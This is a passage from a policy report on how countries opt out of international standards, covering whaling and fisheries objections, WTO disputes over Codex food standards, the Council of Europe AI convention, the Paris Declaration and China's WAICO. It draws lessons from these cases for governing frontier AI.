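Russia and Ecuador wanted more of the fish but did not reject the goal of protecting the stock. A panel can settle a quota dispute like theirs by choosing a figure between the two sides' positions. Norway's dispute with the IWC is harder to settle because no commercial hunt is equivalent to a catch limit of zero. Under the South Pacific rules, Norway would probably have had to stop whaling or leave the IWC.

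The South Pacific procedure applies only to fishing that the binding limit covers. Peru has not agreed to let the commission's jack mackerel limits apply in its coastal waters. The limit for the stock's whole range, which includes those waters, is only one that catches "should not" exceed. In 2022 the total catch exceeded it by 6.6%, and some members complained that Peru had caused an overshoot for the fourth year in a row. Peru did not need to object, because the binding limit did not apply in its coastal waters.

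## Food safety and trade law: when a country wants a stricter rule

The countries that objected to whaling and fishing limits wanted to catch more than the common rule allowed. In food trade, disputes usually arise when a country protects its consumers more strictly than the common standard does, which hurts another country's exporters.

The common standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, or Codex, which WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) set up in 1963. They are voluntary and cover, for example, how much pesticide or veterinary drug may remain in food. Governments used to notify Codex whether they accepted a standard, and could accept it with specified deviations, much as states notify ICAO of their differences from its standards.

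The standards became much more important on 1 January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) came into being.

### How a voluntary standard gained legal force

The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, binds every WTO member. It covers laws that protect people, animals or plants from pests, diseases and harmful substances in food. Governments wanted to stop each other from using health as a pretext for shielding their own farmers. Annex A names Codex as the source of international standards for food safety. Article 3 gives a government three choices.

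| What the government does | Article | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the Codex standard in full | 3.2 | The WTO presumes that the rule is lawful, though a challenger can try to prove otherwise |
| Builds its rule on parts of the standard | 3.1 | The rule is allowed but gets no presumption |
| Aims for a higher level of protection | 3.3 | The government must have a risk assessment and meet the rest of the agreement |

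Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment. For a drug residue in meat, this means evaluating the potential for harm to people who eat the meat. If the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally on the available evidence, but it must seek better evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time. By contrast, the EU did not need a risk assessment to file its stricter aviation rules as differences with ICAO.

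### No duty to protect as much as the standard

The SPS Agreement restricts how governments may protect health but does not require them to protect it. Article 2 gives members a right to take protective measures, and Annex A defines the appropriate level of protection as the level the member deems appropriate. A country that sets no limit for a pesticide, for example, does not breach the agreement.

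Exporting countries have no reason to complain about a limit laxer than the Codex one, because it lets imports in. A lawyer could still argue that such a limit violates Article 3.1, which requires it to be "based on" the standard, since Article 3.3 makes an exception only for higher protection.

In 2012 Codex set a limit of 10 parts per billion in muscle meat for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States had pushed for a Codex limit, but its own limits were looser, at 30 parts per billion for beef and 50 for pork, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*.

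The reporting rules have the same bias, since neither of them would reveal a lax domestic rule. Under Annex B, a government must notify a proposed rule that differs from the international standard only if the rule may significantly affect other members' trade. Article 12.4 asks members to explain why they do not accept a standard as sufficient for imports.

Codex's own acceptance procedure might have done so, because members were supposed to report their local requirements and explain the differences. But in 1999 several delegations told a committee of the Codex Alimentarius Commission that the procedure was redundant or of little practical use now that the WTO agreements existed. Codex abolished it in 2005, according to Suppan of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an American advocacy group.

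### The vote on beef hormones

Many American and Canadian farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The EU banned six of these hormones for that purpose, and from 1989 it also barred imports of meat from treated animals. European consumers feared cancer and other effects. The United States saw the ban as a trade barrier without scientific support.

Codex rejected limits for growth hormones in 1991, when its standards had no force in trade law. It reconsidered them in July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect. The report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission records that Spain, speaking for the EU's members, moved to adjourn the debate and lost by 31 votes to 28. The United States asked for a secret ballot, and the commission then adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

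The limits covered five of the six hormones. For the three that occur naturally in cattle, Codex decided that no numerical limit was needed. The European observer called the secret ballot regrettable and warned that Europe might rethink its participation in Codex, though several EU governments dissociated themselves from the warning. At the same session, the EU won a vote of 33 to 31 to adjourn discussion of a hormone that raises milk yields.

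The United States and Canada could now argue at the WTO that Europe's ban went beyond an international standard.

### What the WTO decided

A first panel ruled against the EU in 1997, and the EU appealed. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body also ruled against the ban but rejected much of the panel's reasoning.

The panel had held that a rule is "based on" a standard only if it provides the same level of protection. The Appellate Body objected that this reading would turn voluntary recommendations into binding law, which WTO members had never agreed to. It called a country's power to choose a higher level of protection an "autonomous right" rather than an exception to a general duty. The complaining country must therefore make an initial case against a stricter rule, and showing that the rule is stricter is not enough.

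The Appellate Body held that a country using this right still needs a risk assessment that reasonably supports its rule. The assessment must address a risk that can be ascertained, since science can never rule out every conceivable harm. It does not have to quantify that risk or show that it exceeds some minimum.

The EU's evidence failed this test because its studies dealt with the cancer risk from hormones in general and did not evaluate residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert put the added risk at between zero and one in a million, but had not studied those residues specifically. The EU also did not rely on Article 5.7, because it defended the ban as a permanent measure.

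### The price of keeping the ban

The EU did not lift the ban by its deadline of 13 May 1999. Under WTO rules, a country that wins a case can then ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators estimated the yearly harm to American exports at $116.8 million, and the United States imposed 100% duties on European products worth that much (Office of the US Trade Representative, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*). The figure for Canada was C$11.3 million (American Society of International Law, *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*).

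The American sum was about 31 cents a year for each of the EU's roughly 375 million residents at the time. The duties hurt only a few exporters, including Roquefort makers, who had nothing to do with beef.

In 2003 the EU replaced the ban with a permanent ban on oestradiol and provisional bans on the other five hormones. It said it now had the necessary science and asked the WTO to end the retaliation. The Appellate Body's 2008 ruling let the United States continue its sanctions and the EU keep its ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. The Appellate Body also decided that evidence can become insufficient again after Codex has set a standard, so a government may still be able to use Article 5.7 if new research casts doubt on earlier conclusions.

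Under a deal made in May 2009, the EU opened a duty-free quota for beef raised without the hormones, and the United States cut its list of penalised products. A 2019 agreement reserved most of the quota, by then 45,000 tonnes, for American producers.

The EU therefore kept its stricter rule despite a Codex vote, two rulings against it and a decade of sanctions. American ranchers who wanted to use the quota had to raise cattle to the European standard. But the EU could afford the penalty and had something to offer in exchange. A small country that depended on the American market might well have given in.

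### Ractopamine and the fight over standards

Codex had another close vote in July 2012, on whether to set a global limit for ractopamine. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted a limit, while the EU, China and others banned ractopamine. Food Safety News explained that an official limit would make it much easier to challenge the bans at the WTO.

This time the EU asked for the secret ballot. Members agreed to one by 92 votes to 41, decided to vote on the limits by 68 to 64, and adopted them by 69 to 67, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) argued that a standard must be universally accepted to apply universally.

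The two sides also disagreed about the science. In 2009, the EU's food safety agency had strongly criticised the data behind the limit, but USDA considered the scientific questions mostly resolved and attributed the opposition to consumer concerns.

Governments were already fighting about hormones in 1991, before Codex standards gained legal force, so close votes alone do not prove that legal force made Codex more political. More direct evidence is that some delegations cited the WTO as the reason for their positions. In 1995 France reserved its position on several cereal standards because the WTO might use their optional provisions as a reference. At a later session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United States objected when a majority adopted guidelines before members could consider their legal effect under the WTO agreements.

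Most of Codex's work remained uncontroversial. The 2012 session that split over ractopamine also adopted more than 270 limits for pesticide residues. The disputes mostly concerned a few products with large export markets. In 2023 Codex again had to vote to adopt limits for a growth promoter, this time zilpaterol (FAO, 2023).

### The parallel rules for industrial products

The SPS Agreement covers only a short list of biological and food risks, so a rule on AI would not come under it. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) applies to most other mandatory product rules, such as those for toys, machinery and medical devices. Three of its provisions limit what a government may require:

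- **Article 2.2** prohibits rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. Health, safety, the environment and national security all count as legitimate.
- **Article 2.4** requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the objective.
- **Article 2.7** asks governments to give "positive consideration" to accepting other countries' rules as equivalent. This is weaker than Article 4 of the SPS Agreement, under which an importing country must accept a foreign measure once the exporter proves that it gives the required protection.

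The TBT Agreement does not require a formal risk assessment. As under the SPS Agreement, a government that follows an international standard gets a presumption in its favour, and a government that has no rule on the subject does not breach the agreement.

The main case on Article 2.4 was about which fish could be sold as sardines. The EU allowed only one European species to use the name, while a Codex standard let Peru sell a Pacific species under a label such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the Appellate Body held that a rule that contradicts a standard cannot be based on that standard. It also held that Peru had to prove that the Codex standard would achieve the EU's aims, and found that Peru had done so.

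Only some documents described as international standards have this effect. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that the organisation behind a standard must be open to every WTO member. The standard at issue came from a regional agreement that new countries could join only by invitation, so it did not qualify. But in the sardine case, the Appellate Body had accepted that a standard can count even if the organisation's members did not adopt it by consensus.

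A safety standard written by a closed group of AI companies or a few governments would therefore probably not count. One from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) probably would, because its membership is open to standards bodies from all WTO members. ISO has published a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, but it sets no limits on model capabilities.

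### Are AI models products or services?

The TBT Agreement covers goods. A robot, a car or a medical scanner is clearly a good even if AI controls it. A customer who uses a model over the internet is more likely buying a service, which comes under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) instead. WTO members have never settled how to classify downloaded software, and downloadable AI models raise the same question.

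This is one reason *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) finds the EU's AI Act hard to assess under WTO agreements. The Act regulates both AI in products and AI offered as a service, so *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines it under both treaties.

GATS has no general counterpart to Article 2.4. In sectors that a country has promised to open, Article VI:5 gives some weight to international standards the country applies, but it does not oblige the country to adopt any. A complete ban could still breach GATS. In 2005 the Appellate Body treated a US ban on online gambling as a quota of zero, which broke a US promise to admit foreign suppliers. If a country had made such a promise for computer services and then banned a type of AI model, it might have to show that the ban was necessary to protect life or public order.

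Neither treaty would readily apply to a rule on how domestic companies train their models. A government cap on the computing power those companies may use, for example, does not keep out any foreign good or service.

### The security exceptions

A government could also argue that it restricts an AI model to protect national security. The WTO treaties on goods and services let a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations.

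In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels may decide whether an emergency in international relations exists. If one does, the member has wide freedom to decide what action is necessary, as long as it acts in good faith. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that steel and aluminium tariffs met this test. The United States did not accept that panels could review the question.

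Rules meant to stop an AI model from helping someone build a weapon might not meet the test in peacetime. A government would usually do better to argue that they protect human life, which the ordinary exceptions cover.

### Complaints about the EU AI Act

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Committee in 2021. Members use the committee to raise concerns about each other's rules, often before any formal case begins. Lachmann (2025) analysed a database of these concerns about digital trade and found that a growing number did not fit the idea of a dialogue that defuses tension. China, the EU and the United States featured prominently, and AI was one of the contentious subjects. In October 2025 the committee was preparing a discussion of critical and emerging technologies, according to the WTO's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI,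 semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025).

Much of the American pressure has gone through other channels. CCIA, an American technology industry group, complained in its *Comments on the U.S. EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) that the council had avoided the AI Act, and urged the US trade representative to use it against burdensome EU digital rules. In April 2025 the US government wrote to the European Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. China took a complaint to the WTO in May 2026, but it concerned EU proposals on cybersecurity and industrial policy (Feng, 2026, *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision*).

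No WTO panel has ruled on whether an AI safety law is compatible with these treaties, and a ruling might be hard to enforce. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved, unless it has agreed to use the substitute arbitration system that the EU, China and others set up.

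### Would an AI safety standard become a ceiling?

Suppose ISO adopts a standard that requires developers to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. One country also requires 30 days of testing by outside experts before any model goes on sale. An American company misses a release date, and the United States complains.

If the model counts as a service, the standard does little to constrain the stricter country. If it counts as a product, the country can argue that its rule adds to the standard without contradicting it. If that argument fails, the United States would have to prove that the standard alone achieves the country's aim at the level of safety the country has chosen. The United States could also propose a less restrictive alternative under Article 2.2, such as shorter testing, but it would have to protect people equally well.

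The stricter country would therefore have a good chance of winning, though evidence would be its weak point. Its case would be stronger if it could show that outside testers find dangers that developers miss. Exempting its own companies or failing to explain why it chose 30 days would hurt its case. The beef case also suggests that the country might not have to change the rule even if it lost, although retaliation could be expensive.

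Governments could reduce the legal risk by stating in the standard that it is a minimum that countries may exceed. It would then be hard to argue that a stricter rule contradicts the standard. Governments could also exempt countries from an SPS-style requirement for risk assessment, which would be hard to meet for abilities that no model has yet shown.

Trade law would do much less about a country that required no testing. Other countries could refuse its models, and the presumption in favour of international standards would help them defend that refusal in the case of goods. But they could not use the TBT Agreement to make the country adopt the standard at home. Keeping a dangerous model off their markets would also not protect them from cyberattacks launched with it from abroad.

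## Artificial intelligence: opt-outs in the agreements reached so far

Two of the main AI texts that governments have agreed to, a Council of Europe treaty and the Paris Declaration, contain no rule as specific as the Codex limit for ractopamine in meat. States seldom need to enter a reservation or notify a difference to avoid a duty under either text, because the drafters left most duties open-ended or excluded the activity altogether. A third agreement, which 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026, founds an organisation that may later write technical standards.

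The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to make activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024, Article 1). Because it is about rights rather than catastrophic accidents, it is not a fair test of how a treaty on frontier AI would work. But it is the first binding treaty on AI, and later negotiators may well start from its wording.

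### A choice about private companies

Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Companies acting on their own account, as frontier AI developers mostly do, come under the weaker Article 3(1)(b). A party must address the risks from their activities in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose, but it can do so either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

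Each party must declare how it will do this when it signs or ratifies, and may change its declaration at any time. It can't use the choice to cut back its existing human rights obligations.

By 23 October 2026 three signatories had made such declarations, which the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces:

- Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors.
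- The EU will also apply them, through its AI Act, and says other EU laws may contribute.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

Norway's commitment is the simplest. The EU's depends heavily on the AI Act, so an amendment to that law could change what companies have to do without any change to the declaration. Ukraine names no measures. Its declaration largely repeats the wording of Article 3, although that article calls for each party to specify how it intends to meet the obligation. Ukraine has not ratified yet and could still add detail.

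These declarations are not reservations, because the International Law Commission's guide excludes statements that choose between options when a treaty requires a choice. Other parties therefore cannot object to a vague declaration through the procedure for reservations, though they can discuss its effects when they meet.

### What falls outside the convention

| Subject | What a party may leave out | Limit | What it must tell the others |
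|---|---|---|---|
| National security, Article 3(2) | AI activities that protect its national security interests | The activities must respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions | Nothing specific |
| Research and development, Article 3(3) | AI systems not yet available for use | The exclusion does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Relevant information about research risks, "as appropriate" |
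| National defence, Article 3(4) | All matters relating to national defence | None in the convention | Nothing specific |
| Federal systems, Article 33 | Some obligations that fall to its constituent states | The convention still applies to the central government | A written reservation on signing or ratifying |

Suppose a company in a country that is party to the convention trains a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks. The research exclusion normally covers the training, but it would not cover a test that ran the model on real networks, where it could expose people's private data. Once the company sells the model, the government must address the risks in the manner it has declared. But if an intelligence agency uses the model to protect national security, the government need not apply the convention to that use, and a military version is outside the convention entirely.

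The convention does not define "made available for use", so governments could disagree about whether a model used only by the company's staff counts. That gap would matter a great deal in a frontier AI treaty, because a company can lose control of a dangerous model, or have it stolen, before any customer has access.

### How scope clauses replace reservations

Without these exclusions, some governments would probably have tried to exclude the same activities by reservation. A state that wanted to exclude all military AI would have needed a reservation that passed the object-and-purpose test, and would have had to notify the other parties, which could have objected. Article 3(4) gives the exclusion to every party without any of these steps, even to governments that might never have asked for it.

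Because all parties have the same exclusions, nobody has to check a long list of national reservations to find out which states owe which duties.

The disadvantage is that other parties may never learn when a government uses an opt-out. A government can decide privately that a surveillance system protects national security, and it has no duty to notify anyone. An aviation authority that files a laxer rule with ICAO at least warns other states, which can then refuse its licences. Article 3(2) does require national security activities to comply with human rights law, but other governments will struggle to check whether a system complies if they do not know it exists.

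Article 34 prohibits every reservation except the one for federal systems. Governments can accept this ban much more easily because the treaty already leaves out defence and makes national security optional, even though the ban appears as strict as the 1958 vehicle agreement, under which a country that accepts a UN Regulation must accept all of it.

The federal clause closely resembles the American reservation to the International Health Regulations. Under the clause, on matters within its constituent states' powers, a federal government has to inform them of the convention's provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. Iran objected when the United States claimed similar terms under the health rules, but the AI convention authorises such terms in advance, which leaves other parties little basis for an objection. The United States, Canada and Switzerland, all federations,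 have signed the convention. If one of them made the reservation and a state or provincial police force then used a biased AI system, the central government's only obligation to the other parties might be to inform the state or province of the provisions and encourage it to act.

### Flexible duties and weak supervision

Many of the duties that remain are also flexible. Article 16 requires governments to adopt measures for identifying and reducing AI risks, but those measures have to require testing before first use only "where appropriate". One government could demand months of outside testing for every frontier model while another decided that testing was unnecessary, and both could claim to comply. Article 16 also requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, but does not require it to adopt one.

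Article 22 of the convention preserves each party's right to give wider protection, so the common rule is explicitly a minimum. That minimum is hard to measure because the convention contains no numerical limits or test methods.

Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member governments, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports cover what the party has done about public authorities and private actors under Article 3(1). The reporting article does not require parties to state how often they have relied on the national security exclusion. The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention and examine the effects of reservations and declarations, but it cannot penalise a party.

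Each government must also set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. This could be the stronger check if governments fund it properly, because the convention leaves disputes between parties to negotiation or another peaceful method they agree on. No party can take another to a court or panel under the convention alone.

The treaty would be difficult to amend, because every party must accept an amendment after the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body, approves it. Governments abandoned a much easier requirement for shipping treaties, acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, because amendments kept failing to take effect. The preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, so willing states could adopt stricter rules among themselves. A party can leave for any reason, a little over three months after giving notice.

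### Many signatures and one ratification

Twenty states and the EU had signed the convention by 23 October 2026. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China has not signed. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe 2026).

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Once it has these, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after that October count, it could not have come into force before 1 February 2027.

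Broad exclusions have so far helped to attract signatures but have not produced many commitments. Governments may just be slow to ratify, since many change their own law first. But after two years the convention still bound nobody, which makes it hard to argue that wide participation justified the exclusions.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris that deals much more directly with frontier AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each:

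- States: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- Companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and Domyn.

Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, gave a different count: six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration remains open to new endorsements.

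The declaration is a political statement with no articles on ratification, reservations or withdrawal, and a signatory could withdraw its support without them. As Scott pointed out, it is also unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

Its most important promise on safety rules is to ensure "strict compliance" with rigorous standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The promise covers the whole life of a model. The same authorities are to oversee compliance, with independent evaluation by third parties.

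This clause in the Paris Declaration makes each country's own standard the measure of compliance. Under the Chicago Convention, a government compares its national rule with ICAO's and reports the difference. The clause sets no common standard, so a government with lax rules is not deviating from anything. The only lower limit is the word "rigorous", and the declaration names nobody to judge whether a standard is rigorous enough.

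One hypothetical country might require outside experts to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, while another might recognise each developer's own safety policy as sufficient. A developer could follow the rules in either country and say that it had kept the promise. In a third country, where no authority had set or recognised a standard, the developer would have nothing to comply with.

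The declaration also doesn't identify the competent authority when a company trains a model in one country and sells it in another. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have their headquarters in the United States, whose government did not sign. If the home country has authority, American standards, or the lack of them, would determine what these companies had promised. If every country where the model is sold has authority, the companies would have to meet several sets of standards. The text supports either reading, though the second protects people better.

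The clause can also be read more favourably. The signatories also committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which common technical standards would support. National authorities could later recognise those standards, and the clause would then make them apply in each country. The clause also does not require a government to accept another government's approval, so a cautious country could refuse it, which importers of European cars could not do during the diesel scandal. Whether this reading proves correct depends on standards that the signatories have not yet written.

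Other promises in the declaration leave room of their own:

| Subject | What the signatories promised | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
| Shutting down models | Developers will build ways to stop operations "within their control" | Copies that other people have downloaded |
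| Publishing test results | Signatories will publish "non-sensitive" findings in a standard format | Who decides what is sensitive |
| Reporting incidents | Signatories recognise "the value of" stronger reporting arrangements | Whether anyone must report a particular incident |
| Damage across borders | Governments recognise the need for clear legal responsibility | What the law should say and by when |

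The promise on shutdown expressly covers training and a company's internal use of its models, which makes it firmer than it may look. The Council of Europe convention largely leaves out training and is unclear about internal use. The promise on incidents is the weakest because it only recognises the value of reporting, so a government or company could stay silent after a serious incident without breaking it. However, the declaration also commits governments to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, who might report an incident that a company had hidden.

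### Can testing institutes make results comparable?

The promise to publish results in a standard format will help only if different institutes get similar results from the same model. The declaration gives part of this work to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes that test AI. According to Government.nl, the signatories think the network can make evaluation methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions.

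The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its general academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a given text without inventing facts, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025 members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, in a further exercise covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

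Mutual recognition would need joint testing of this kind. If two institutes give the same model different scores because one allowed it more attempts at each task, a government cannot tell whether a low score means that the model is safe or that it had too few attempts. Joint testing can reveal such differences and help institutes agree on a method, but it cannot oblige a government to use that method, delay a dangerous model or publish an embarrassing result. Even with comparable scores, two governments could reach opposite decisions because they differ on how much risk to accept.

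### American opposition at the Security Council

The Paris Declaration counts the UN Security Council's 23 September 2026 meeting on AI among the efforts that prepared the ground for cooperation. At that meeting, the United States opposed international governance structures for AI. It had taken a similar position a year earlier, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

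The American position is a larger obstacle than any opt-out clause. An objection procedure or a federal clause can make a treaty tolerable to a government that dislikes some of its rules, but it does little to persuade one that objects to the international body itself. But the United States helped found the testing network, which suggests it may accept technical cooperation that leaves decisions to national governments.

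American companies can still make promises without their government, as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did in Paris. But Google and Meta were free not to, and no signatory government can compel them to follow the declaration in the United States.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has promoted its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam followed on 31 July.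 Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported that the ministry counted 38 founding members by November.

China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its aims include international cooperation and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction".

WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. Harmonising standards could mean publishing voluntary ones, as Codex does, or adopting rules that bind members unless they opt out, as ICAO does. The summary mentions no power to bind members. China's foreign ministry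 spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and on building developing countries' capacity, which sounds closer to the Codex model.

Even voluntary standards from WAICO could acquire some legal force under the TBT Agreement if the organisation is open to every WTO member. Guo said China welcomed more countries to join. If admission is as open as that suggests, a WTO member could argue that a stricter American or European rule on AI products departs from an international standard.

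China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision that attaches no reservation (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Guo said China was the first member to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). That instruction suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

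If the Vienna Convention's default rule on reservations applied to WAICO, a government that wanted to join but opt out of its standards work would need approval from the organisation's competent organ. Iceland had to win a vote of this kind to rejoin the International Whaling Commission with its reservation. But if WAICO's standards are voluntary, a member could ignore them without a reservation.

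## What the cases have in common and where they differ

This section compares seven cases with long enough records, two from aviation and one each from road vehicles, shipping, public health, whaling and food trade. The table compares them on the five questions about deviations. In the last column, "held" means that most of the states or companies the rule targeted did what it required.

| Case | Who deviates? | In which direction? | Can others see it? | Who bears the harm? | What may others do? | Did the common rule hold? |
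|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences from ICAO standards | Any member, often an authority short of staff | Both | Only if the state files or an audit finds it | Passengers, at home and abroad | Reject certificates below the minimum and refuse entry | Mostly, where airlines need foreign markets |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The home regulator of a leading manufacturer | Laxer | Hardly at all before the crashes | Passengers in every country that flew it | Ground the aircraft and review the design | Not until after two crashes |
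| Vehicle approvals | Carmakers, and authorities that checked them poorly | Laxer | Not until outsiders tested cars on the road | Anyone breathing the exhaust | Little at the time, more in the EU since 2020 | In the laboratory but not on the road |
| Shipping | A minority of flag states | Laxer | Partly, through certificates and inspections | Crews and coastal states | Detain ships and ban them from ports | Mostly, for ships that call at strict ports |
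| International Health Regulations | Rich and poor governments alike | Stricter on travel, laxer on reporting | Often not | Countries that report outbreaks, or everyone if a country hides one | Ask for reasons | Not on travel, and unevenly on reporting |
| Whaling and fisheries | The main whaling states and a few fishing states | Laxer | Yes for objections, no for falsified catches | Shared stocks | Nothing under the whaling treaty, a panel review in the South Pacific | Only in part for whales, mostly for jack mackerel on the high seas |
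| Food standards | Large importers, above all the EU | Stricter | Yes, if the rule affects trade | Foreign exporters | Sue at the WTO and raise tariffs | As a reference point but not as a ceiling |

The legal route a state uses to deviate from a standard is a poor guide to the result. The shipping and whaling treaties both let a state object to a new rule, but only the shipping treaty exposes the objector to a penalty. Several of the worst deviations used no official route. Volkswagen hid its software, the Soviet Union falsified its whaling figures, and three West African governments gave WHO Ebola counts that were too low.

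### Notification informs but seldom corrects

A state that files a difference with ICAO warns foreign pilots, but other members cannot reject the filing and ICAO cannot make the state change its rule. Norway's objection to the whaling moratorium has been public since 1982, and Norwegian boats still hunt whales. When governments restricted travel at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO could ask those that reported their measures to reconsider, but it could not overrule them.

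Two procedures did better, in that a notice of deviation leads to a decision by someone other than the deviating state. Russia's 2023 objection to its jack mackerel quota went to a panel, and Russia appears to have accepted a lower quota than the one it had set for itself. Under the 1958 vehicle agreement, other countries vote on whether they must accept an exemption for new technology.

Stronger consequences also discourage states from filing, which is a problem for ICAO when states have serious safety shortfalls and for WHO when they have outbreaks. The problem is probably smaller in fisheries, because thousands of extra tonnes of fish are easier to notice than a shortage of aviation inspectors.

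### Control of access

Countries tended to scale back lax deviations when other countries controlled something they valued. Thailand rebuilt its aviation authority when its airlines risked losing foreign markets, and Japan gave up its whaling objection to protect its fishing rights in American waters.

Cameroon is a counterexample. European ports detain its ships far more often than average, yet its record got worse in 2025. One likely reason is that detention costs the shipowner money while the registry keeps collecting fees. Pressure also fails when a state has already lost access, as with Russian airlines in Europe. And the country that controls access has to be willing to restrict it. The United States, for example, certified Norway over whaling in 1993 but imposed no trade sanctions.

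Control of access can punish a cautious or honest state as well as make a lax one improve. The United States used tariffs against a European food rule that was stricter than the common standard, and foreign governments restricted travel from Uganda after it openly reported Ebola.

### Recognition and the right to suspend it

Authorities that had accepted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX could still ground it, and they did so within days of the second crash. But during the diesel scandal, an EU country could not withdraw an approval that another member had granted. The EU has since let each member restrict non-compliant cars on its own territory. These cases are good evidence that a country should accept foreign approvals only if it can quickly stop accepting them.

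But the right to suspend is of little use to an authority that does not know about the danger. Foreign regulators could have grounded the MAX after the first crash but waited more than four months. American agencies did not have to recognize European approvals, yet they approved Volkswagen's diesels for years. In both cases the decisive evidence came from outside the approval system, from crashes for the MAX and from a university's road tests for Volkswagen.

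An unconditional right to suspend recognition would also defeat its purpose, since a government could use it to protect its own manufacturers. The transatlantic aviation agreement addresses this by allowing an authority to take immediate safety measures but requiring it to inform the other side within 15 days.

### When the rule's main targets opt out

Whaling is the clearest case of opt-outs exempting a rule's main targets. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium and then accounted for 97% of the non-indigenous catch in 1986/87. Russia's 2023 fishing objection mattered much less because the extra 2,803 tonnes it allocated itself came to about 0.3% of the total catch limit.

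Although nobody could have counted on it in 1982, the whale catch still fell steeply, largely because of American pressure and falling demand. The objections therefore weakened the moratorium as law more than they harmed whales.

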